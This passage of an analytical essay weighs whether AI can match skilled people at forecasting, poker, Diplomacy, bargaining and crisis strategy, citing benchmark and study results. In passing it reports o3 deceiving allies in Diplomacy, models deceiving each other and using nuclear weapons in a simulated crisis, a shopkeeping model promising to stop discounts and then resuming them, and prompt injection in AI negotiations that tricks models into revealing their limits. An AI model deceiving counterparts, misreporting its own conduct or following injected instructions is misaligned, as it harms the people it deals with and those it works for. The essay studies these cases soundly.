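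These percentages don't mean that better judgment alone would remove three quarters of the error. Removing noise helps more when a forecaster has good information, so Satopää and colleagues averaged the effect of each correction over every order in which one could make them. To see what better judgment would achieve without new information, we can put their estimates for untrained individuals and superforecasters into their formula:

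| Forecaster in the model | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained person working alone | 0.25 |
| The same information, without bias or noise | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters' information, without bias or noise | 0.10 |
| Perfect information, without bias or noise | 0 |

On these figures, nearly half of an untrained person's error came from misusing information they already had. Some of the rest came from lacking information that superforecasters found. We can't tell from the model how much of the last 0.10 was irreducible, because even superforecasters may have missed things.

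These figures are only a rough guide, because real forecasters did better than the model predicts. Untrained people scored 0.19, and superforecasters scored 0.08, which is better than the best score possible in the model for anyone with their information. About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through unusually perceptive reading of the news.

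Older research also shows that inconsistency can make experts less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used only information the clinicians also had, but they always gave the same diagnosis for the same scores. Consistency may also help explain why simple rules predicted more accurately than Tetlock's experts.

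Groups can remove much of the noise without a machine. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. An AI whose only advantage over people is consistency might therefore beat an individual expert easily but a well-run group only narrowly.

### How predictable are societies?

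Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy because they consider politics and business chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month. A forecaster whose initial measurements are off by 0.1% will be completely wrong after about ten months, since ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Measurements a thousand times more precise would keep the forecast useful for only about ten months longer.

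If societies work like this, even a huge advantage in data or intelligence would extend forecasts only a little. But the gain depends on how quickly errors grow in politics, and Barak and Edelman illustrate the idea with a sketch without estimating that rate. An improvement in measurement that adds ten months to a forecast when errors double every month would add a century if they doubled every ten years.

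Some things remain predictable in a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but we know summer will be warmer than winter. Likewise, a forecaster may be unable to say who will govern a country in 20 years but still have a good idea of how many old people will live there. The specialists who forecast nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead did better than the average rate, but on very few cases.

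Kahneman and Klein are more pessimistic about long-term political forecasts, which they say are made in an environment with practically no valid cues. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have predicted the sex of those eggs. This is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of a century, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of whether a government will fall within two years.

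Their main evidence that the task is impossible is that Tetlock's experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers". However, the experts did beat the undergraduates, and statistical models did much better still on the same questions. The models could not have done so without valid cues, so the experts' failure was at least partly avoidable.

The superforecasters' lasting lead on short-range questions is stronger evidence that skill improves political forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the lead held across hundreds of these questions on many subjects, but we can't tell from them whether such skill extends to forecasts for the next decade.

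### Poker: adaptive opponents with plenty of practice

Politics often combines adaptive opponents with poor feedback, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to experts' errors. Poker also has adaptive opponents, but its feedback is much better. Kahneman and Klein say that poker has valid cues and that people can become skilled at it, even though a good decision can still lose.

For example, suppose a player must pay £20 to stay in a hand for a 25% chance of winning the £100 already on the table. Staying in loses three times out of four but gains £10 on average (a quarter of £100 minus three quarters of £20). A player who makes many such decisions will come out ahead. Players can also check some of their decisions directly, because opponents sometimes have to show their cards at the end of a hand.

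Opponents who hide information and adapt therefore don't by themselves prevent people from acquiring skill. Kahneman and Klein infer this from how poker works and don't measure professionals' results. They put warfare in the same category as poker because in both, the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. But a general can't fight thousands of similar battles, and the side that loses one may not get another chance. So generals may lack skill because they get too little practice, even where a skilled choice is possible.

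### Fund management: clear results with fierce competition

Managers of active investment funds choose shares to try to beat a market index, which passive funds copy. Anyone can compare their returns with the index to a fraction of a percentage point, yet most active managers do worse than the index. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, 67% of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025.

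Active funds seem to do no better over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that only 5% of active funds specialising in large, fast-growing companies survived and beat their passive benchmark over ten years, and fewer than 1% did over 20 years.

Fees explain only part of this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of large-company accounts run for institutions did worse than the index in 2025 before fees. Results also depend on the market. In the year to June 2026, 49% of active managers of small-company funds beat their passive rivals, compared with 27% of large-company managers, according to Funds Society.

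Few successful funds stay on top. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that among funds that invest in medium-sized companies, none in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there for the next four years. This is a very strict test. If rankings were random, only one in 256 of these funds would pass, so a group of a hundred would usually have none that passed.

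In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, funds ranked in the top half stayed there for five years less often than they would have by chance. This suggests that something reverses the rankings, such as a style of investing going out of fashion. S&P attributes the result to luck, but luck alone would have produced the chance rate.

Active managers may fail because their competitors are too good. As Kahneman and Klein point out, if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, investors would buy it until the price reflected that information. Analysts can therefore be good at judging whether a company will succeed without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. The market is unpredictable partly because many capable investors look for useful cues, and their trading removes the ones they find.

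Fund results are also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose a manager's skill adds one percentage point a year to the fund's return over the index, on average, but luck typically moves each year's result by five points either way. After ten years, luck still typically shifts the manager's average by about 1.6 points, which is more than the advantage from skill. The advantage would be twice the typical effect of luck only after about a hundred years. Managers can therefore verify their results easily and still learn very little from them, although they may learn more from individual trades.

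Negotiators and diplomats usually deal with one person or a small group, whose habits and interests may remain useful cues for years because no crowd of competitors is exploiting them. But they get far fewer repetitions than poker players, and they can't find out afterwards what the other side was hiding. Even so, the success of role-play in predicting conflicts suggests that useful cues exist.

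## How do AI systems now compare with people at these tasks?

The best AI systems now predict events a few months ahead about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Researchers know much less about how AI does against skilled opponents who adapt to it. Special-purpose programs have beaten professionals at poker, but few studies have tested language models against experienced people. In those few, the people had little chance to learn the model's patterns.

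### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench is a continuing test that asks AI systems for the probabilities of hundreds of future events. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and the rest concern data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

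Cassi's system, the best of these, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. On the questions from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. Superforecasters still came first overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

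The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally depend on teamwork and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its own research shows that teams do better. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic client job uses at least 16. The company also objects that many of the questions, such as whether Messi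 would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike those that governments and companies ask.

Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. For each platform question, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the price unchanged would score about 71, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 68 when they saw the price and 52 when they didn't, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

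Cassi scored 76.6, ahead of both the market and the superforecasters, who also saw the market prices and scored 75.6. Copying those prices therefore can't fully explain Cassi's result. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Dominus treats Cassi as an exception because the institute had already singled it out. But the institute did so because Cassi ranked first, so some of its lead over the market may still be luck.

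Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, and superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90%. The cut happened, but such results are weak evidence of better judgment. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and a forecaster who rounds 92% up to 100% will score better than the market until a decision goes against expectations.

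### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at about the same time, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the combined forecast with that of the professionals.

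A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome about a 41% chance and the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

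According to Metaculus, all ten professionals beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four of them did by summer 2026. The professionals still led by 0.26 points per question, but this is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The bots' improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but the change between spring and summer 2026 could be.

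Two teams can perform differently even when the average difference between their scores is near zero. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but that the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were also slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on those with several possible answers, though there were only 21 of the first kind and 9 of the second.

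The professionals may use AI tools for their research, so Metaculus is comparing AI with people who have AI to help them. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top forecasters already use such tools. He used to think that AI's weaker judgment would keep it behind people. He now thinks that people often use judgment to avoid analysis that would take too long, and that AI can do that analysis instead. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

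AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September an AI won for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Answering more questions also helps, so a bot that answers consistently will beat most casual players. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too.

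### Do these results refute the predicted ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, especially in teams. The Metaculus teams' level finish in summer 2026 fits that prediction. The Cup result looks more like AI superiority, but the winning AI beat individuals rather than a team, and on one small set of questions. If a bot team beat the professionals by several points for several seasons, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

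The recent trend doesn't show whether people are close to the ceiling. If they are, the bots should catch up with them and then stop improving relative to them. Scores since spring 2026 fit that pattern, but two seasons are too few to distinguish a lasting halt from a pause. De Neufville expects further improvement because some of the bots' faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, are easy to fix.

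These tests also leave out much of what makes politics and strategy hard. Nearly all the questions resolve within months, so both people and developers get fairly quick feedback. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years ahead, but few of those questions have resolved. The forecasts also don't affect the outcomes. A bot's prediction of Tesla's deliveries doesn't change how many cars Tesla delivers, whereas a rival that learns of a company's plan may change its own plan in response.

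Someone choosing a strategy also needs to predict what would happen under each option. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, although nobody had measured this recently.

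In real life, people see only the outcome of the option they chose, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. This would let them measure whether an AI understands consequences, at least in a world much simpler than the real one.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares subject experts' forecasts with those of three AI companies. But the experts' forecasts cover only six events, so even when all six have resolved, the results will provide little evidence about who is better.

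### How did programs beat poker professionals?

Pluribus, the program that Maloo contrasts with language models, was the first to beat professionals at poker with six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm describe how it played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each time against five professionals. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a large margin between strong players. (A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.)

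Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, at first choosing its actions at random. After a hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and then chose the better ones more often. After a great many hands, its strategy mixed actions in proportions that were hard to exploit.

Bluffing shows why the proportions matter. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and a player bets another £100 on the last round. The opponent must pay £100 for a chance to win £200. If half of the player's bets are bluffs, an opponent who notices can call every time and gain £50 on average. If none are bluffs, the opponent can fold every time, and the player's best hands win nothing extra. If one third are bluffs, calling and folding have the same average result, so the opponent can't gain by knowing how often the player bluffs.

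Pluribus didn't adjust to its opponents. The professionals could adjust to it because every player kept the same alias throughout, but over 12 days they didn't find a way to win.

An earlier program, Libratus, faced an even better test of this kind in 2017, when it played two-player poker against four leading professionals for 20 days and 120,000 hands. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for its weaknesses, while Libratus improved its replies overnight to the bet sizes they had been trying. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. AI can therefore beat experts who hide information, adapt and work together, at least when it can practise the exact game.

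This method is hard to apply to language models. A poker program has a short list of legal actions and an exact score for each hand, so it can practise against itself as often as its computers allow. A negotiator can say almost anything, and no program can score the result of a conversation as reliably as it can count chips. A language model also normally chooses how to play the hand it has without working out how it would have played every other hand, so it could describe the right bluffing frequency and still bluff too often.

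In a zero-sum game such as two-player poker, a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. But a negotiator who needs the other side's cooperation has no such guarantee. If the other side expects an equal split and walks away from anything less, a strategy that works well against other programs may produce no deal.

### Can language models win at Diplomacy?

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than poker is. Seven players compete for control of Europe, talk in private and then all move at once. Players need allies to get far, but the rules don't force allies to keep their promises.

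Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages that fitted the plan.

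The players didn't know they were facing an AI, and each met it only a few times, so they had little reason or opportunity to study its habits. Cicero may also have won mainly by choosing good moves, the part of the game that most resembles chess. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) organised about two dozen further games and found that Cicero regularly outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

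Recent general-purpose models have mostly played Diplomacy against each other. When the media company Every ran such games in 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, partly because it deceived its allies. This shows that o3 could plan a betrayal that worked against other models, but an experienced human player might have anticipated it.

### What happens when models bargain with people?

Some of the clearest evidence that people can exploit AI systems comes from a small shop that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in its office for about a month in spring 2025. The model set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system. Most customers were Anthropic staff, who soon learned that it readily went along with requests and talked it into discounts. It also gave some goods away. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. It replied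 that this was a problem and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

This closely matches the exploitation that Maloo describes, and the customers didn't need to be skilled negotiators. Anthropic later used newer models and added more checks, and the shop mostly made a profit, although staff still found ways to lead it towards bad deals. Part of the original weakness could therefore be fixed without giving a model years of experience. However, the demonstration had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and some customers were trying to trick the AI for fun, which they might have done less to a colleague.

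Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game and ran the same game with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People and models ended up with similar gains overall. The models made cautious offers that conceded a lot and were rarely refused, while people took more risks and cared more about fairness.

Similar gains in separate games don't mean that the models would do as well as people when playing against them. A group of generous traders can do well among themselves because they complete so many deals, but one greedy person joining the group could take much of what they gain. The same was true of the buyers and sellers in the earlier example who thought two steps ahead.

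*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI bargaining, had no human bargainers. People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions generally did better, while those with dominant instructions were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants also used prompt injection, writing messages that trick the other model into following the sender's instructions, for example by revealing what it would accept. Human negotiators don't have this weakness in the same form, and an experienced person bargaining with a model could learn to exploit it.

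These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may be much harder to exploit. But there seems to be no published experiment in which professional negotiators bargain with a current model for real money often enough to learn its habits.

### Can AI persuade people to do something costly?

AI can change opinions at least as well as ordinary people can. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people answered quiz questions for money while either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. They followed Claude's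 advice more often than the human's, even when it was wrong and lowered their earnings. The loss was real but small, and they didn't know they were acting against their interests, because they thought the answer might be right. A fair test of the prediction about persuasion in *AI as Normal Technology* would need trained human persuaders and an action that people know is against their interests, such as giving up a valuable legal claim. These experiments had neither, so they show that AI is persuasive but don't refute the prediction.

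### How well do language models play poker?

Researchers have tested recent language models at poker mainly against other programs. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models against GTOWizard, a very strong program for two-player poker. Each model played alone and then with rules written by experienced players. The rules sorted each situation into one of about 60 types, gave the model advice for that type and limited it to a few sensible actions.

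| Model | Result alone (big blinds per 100 hands) | Result with expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

Every model lost, but a player who folded every hand would lose 75. Slumbot, the best openly available poker program before 2025, lost 19.4 to GTOWizard. GPT-5.5 therefore did better than Slumbot even without the rules, although it wasn't built to play poker.

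Some of the models' mistakes were basic. In one hand, Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven and had three fours with the shared cards, but it described its hand as a king and a queen and concluded that it had nothing. Li and colleagues think the models also often apply the wrong principle even though they know the right ones. A model can explain when to bluff and when to consider the price of calling, but in a real hand several principles apply at once and it must decide which matters most. The rules helped because they largely determined which principle to apply.

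These losses seem to come more from poor use of existing knowledge than from the limit Maloo describes. The rules cut them by 49% to 61% without further training or experience of being punished by opponents. But the people who wrote the rules had that experience from years of playing for high stakes, so the models' improvement partly depended on it.

These results don't show that GPT-5.5 would beat professionals. Libratus beat them by 14.7, and GPT-5.5 with the rules lost only 5.7 to GTOWizard, another very strong program. But GTOWizard plays a balanced strategy, which doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's bad habits. Professionals look for such habits, and if a model always followed the same published rules, they could study those too.

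Models do better against weaker programs. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026), GPT-4o beat two programs that had learned poker by trial and error, and lost to a third. Both GPT-4o and o4-mini lost to a program that used a balanced strategy. Despite the paper's title, these results are weak evidence of how models compare with professionals. Nobody seems to have repeated the Libratus match with a current language model. It would be one of the easier tests to arrange, because poker has a clear score and many professionals would play for a prize.

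### What do simulated crises show?

Crisis simulations are the closest of these tests to statecraft, but they have no clear score. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on some actions. The comparison shows how closely the models resembled experts, not whose choices were better, and Friedman's findings on officials show that experts can judge poorly.

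In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model announced what it would do but could then do something else. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about whether the other side's threats were credible. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give in completely.

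The models could clearly treat a polite message as part of a contest. Maloo doubts that they do this unprompted, but in this game they were told they had a rival. It is unclear whether they played well, because each played only against other models, and a model can win often against others that share its mistakes. Their frequent use of nuclear weapons might reflect bad judgment or the fact that nobody dies in the game.

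A better test would let experienced diplomats or officers play the same model many times, discuss its behaviour between games and try to exploit it, as the poker professionals did with Libratus. No published crisis simulation appears to have done this with a current model. The test would also need experienced people to take the model's place against the same opponents, to show whether these people are any harder to exploit.

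## Does human failure weaken the proposed limit?

Human failure weakens the shortfall claim, that AI will stay below skilled people in politics, strategy and negotiation, because it lowers the standard AI has to reach. But if experts fail because events are unpredictable, their failure supports the ceiling claim, that people are already near the best possible performance.

### How well do the premises hold?

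Politicians and negotiators get poor feedback and face opponents who adapt when they negotiate peace or decide whether to go to war, but not in all their work. For example, someone who forecasts elections a few months ahead soon learns the results. The reply that human experts also fail applies best to decisions with late or unclear results, which are also the ones where researchers know least about how well anyone performs.

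Maloo notes that it is hard to train a model on outcomes because nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation closes. Human learners, such as junior lawyers, face much the same delay. But people also argue and bargain throughout their lives with others whose reactions they see at once, and a model that learns from text misses most of that practice.

The evidence on how well experts predict is mixed. Tetlock's experts were less accurate than simple rules, and Green and Armstrong's were barely better than guessing, but the Canadian intelligence analysts and the superforecasters did well. The reply is therefore most convincing if one compares AI with an expert who works alone and never checks their forecasts against outcomes.

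The weakest step is the inference that the same conditions hold back people and AI alike. Scarce feedback does more harm to a learner who needs many examples, and current AI seems to need far more than people do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a response to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. The group suspects that the difference comes from how much each learns from the same amount of data, and expects AI to improve at this.

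AI also has an advantage, because developers can pool the experience of many copies of a model. A person who negotiates 50 deals a year needs 20 years to reach 1,000, while a model that handled 10,000 a day would need less than three hours. Its developers would still have to wait to learn how the deals turned out. Nobody seems to have measured whether this advantage outweighs AI's need for more examples.

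People reached their own level despite poor feedback, so poor feedback alone doesn't have to keep AI below that level. This doesn't show that AI will match people, which would take direct evidence, such as the forecasting tests in which AI has roughly caught up. Whether an AI at the human level could cause a catastrophe is a separate question.

### Why the cause of failure matters

The table shows how each cause of expert failure would affect the two claims.

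| Why experts fail | Shortfall claim | Ceiling claim |
|---|---|---|
| They get poor feedback | Weaker, unless AI needs more feedback than people | Weaker, though AI may lack the feedback to do better |
| They misuse what they know | Weaker | Weaker |
| The world is unpredictable | Weaker | Stronger |
| Their opponents are equally skilled | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If events are unpredictable, the shortfall claim is weaker, because people have little skill that AI could lack. But nobody expects a machine to be any better than a person at calling coin tosses, so someone who argues that experts are hopeless because politics is random has largely accepted the ceiling claim.

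Arguing instead that experts reason badly avoids this problem, and there is good evidence that they do. Friedman's officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. However, Narayanan and Kapoor set their ceiling at the level of trained people, particularly teams, who have already corrected many of these errors. The failures of overconfident officials hardly affect that version of the claim. A critic would have to show that the best human teams also leave much room for improvement.

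Bargaining offers a clearer test than politics because theorists can sometimes calculate the best result bargainers could achieve. Sopher and Sopher's silent traders fell short of that by only about 11% of the possible gains.

Equally skilled opponents leave both claims unchanged because a record against equals doesn't show how an expert would do against an AI.

### Do people learn from being exploited?

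Maloo concedes that humans are exploitable but says that they learn from being exploited over a career, while language models don't. Research on experience seems to count against this. Tetlock found that years of experience made no noticeable difference to the accuracy of forecasts. In Green and Armstrong's study, the less experienced experts were right slightly more often than the more experienced ones.

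But neither Tetlock nor Green and Armstrong studied the relevant kind of expert, people who face opponents every week and do worse when they are predictable, such as litigators or professional poker players. Poker, at least, meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning. Tetlock's forecasters watched politics from outside, and no foreign government changed its policy to make them wrong. Green and Armstrong's experts read a disguised account of a conflict between strangers and never dealt with them.

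Negotiators probably learn more from being exploited when they can see it happen. If a lawyer makes a careless concession and the other side immediately builds its case on it, she will be more careful next time. But a buyer who pays £5,000 more than the seller would have accepted usually doesn't find out, and may even think he got a bargain. That fits Thompson's finding that practice improved negotiators' trading far more than their ability to recognise shared interests.

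Maloo's point is therefore plausible for people who compete often and can see how they lost. It is much less plausible for heads of government, who may face only one or two major wars in a career. No study seems to have measured whether negotiators become harder to exploit with experience. One could test this by having the same opponents bargain repeatedly with beginners, veterans and a language model, and comparing how much the opponents' results improve against each.

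Maloo also says that a model can't adapt during a negotiation because it doesn't observe the other side probing. This is too strong, because a language model normally receives the earlier conversation as input for each reply. It therefore has the evidence of probing, even if it fails to use it.

A more serious problem is that a model without a record of past negotiations starts each one afresh, while a person remembers losing badly last month. Developers can give a model such records or retrain it, as Anthropic's improvements to its shopkeeper suggest. This problem handicaps a model that someone deploys and leaves alone, but it isn't a permanent difference between people and AI.

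### Can equal averages hide unequal weaknesses?

An AI can match people's average results and still be easier to exploit. Suppose a person and a model each earn £100 per deal against opponents who don't know them, but against opponents who have studied their habits, the person earns £90 and the model £40. If one opponent in ten has studied them, the averages are £99 and £94, and a small experiment would probably miss the difference. If every opponent has studied them, the averages fall to £90 and £40.

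Most comparisons between language models and people resemble the case with few informed opponents. For instance, GPT-4o and people gained similar amounts in the trading game, but neither faced an opponent who had learned its habits. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that models fall short of people in adversarial environments. The forecasting results don't test that claim either, because the questions don't adapt to the forecaster.

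But the missing evidence is no reason to favour people either. They have well-known weaknesses, such as overconfidence, and Libratus showed that a machine can be harder to exploit than poker professionals.

### What if every copy has the same weakness?

Even if a model is no easier to exploit than one person, using it widely can make its weaknesses more valuable to opponents. Suppose that finding a negotiator's weakness costs £10,000 and exploiting it brings in an extra £500 per deal. An opponent who expects ten more deals with a person would gain only £5,000, so studying that person isn't worth the cost. If 1,000 firms use the same model, one deal with each would bring in an extra £500,000. The opponent could also sell what they learned to others.

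Human negotiators vary more, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan of decision-makers who all adopt one scoring rule. The rule may look best to each of them, but they then fail in the same cases, which can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Switching to a different company's model may offer only partial protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, for people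 as well. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which models came from the same company.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the same problem in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 568 Metaculus questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors always rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people and concludes that the three models amount to a single source with some noise.

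This comparison probably exaggerates how much the models reason alike. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Suppose two people both know which incumbents have an 80% chance of winning and which have a 20% chance, as Ben did in the earlier example. Each independently makes a random mistake of 20 percentage points, up or down. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. The human figure comes from other research, so a fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

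*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point more generally. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The evidence that models share errors is still good, but the size of the problem is uncertain. None of these studies tested whether a bargaining trick that works on one model also works on another.

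People share weaknesses too. Nearly all of Thompson and Hastie's negotiators made the fixed-sum error about the other side's interests, so an opponent could have relied on it without studying anyone. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. This is weak evidence because it covers only five areas, but models could plausibly pick up human biases from human writing.

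Shared weaknesses are also easier to repair. A developer who discovers a trick can change the model once and protect every firm that uses the new version, whereas a law firm can't retrain all its negotiators quickly. The damage depends on whether opponents find a weakness before the developer does, and how long they can use it. In negotiation they might use it for a long time, because a firm that gets slightly worse deals may not notice. Firms could make exploitation harder by comparing results across many deals and giving their copies of the model different instructions.

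### Do institutions make people harder to beat?

People rarely make important decisions alone. Colleagues usually check their work, as they did for the Canadian analysts, so studies of isolated experts may underestimate how well an organisation performs. If AI has to match organisations, human failure lowers the standard less than it first appears.

AI can work inside organisations too, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways of catching its mistakes. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a limit, such as a maximum discount, and access controls can keep it away from information it doesn't need. A negotiating model can't reveal the highest price its firm would pay if it has no access to that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every decision, because the person tends to approve them without properly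 checking, or the firm loses to less careful competitors.

A second AI may be a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Simply adding more systems doesn't solve this. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Many of the extra bots were presumably bad forecasters, but that also shows that the quality of a committee's members matters as well as their number.

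Reviewers with different knowledge should help more, whether they are people or differently built AI systems. The objection from institutions is therefore a good reason to compare whole organisations with and without AI, but it doesn't show that AI must do worse. The objection also assumes that institutions work well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call institutions an important source of stability while AI changes society, but say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

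### Is AI falling behind on open-ended work?

A better argument for the shortfall claim relies on AI's results instead of human skill. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. If so, rapid progress in coding and mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will become good at strategy.

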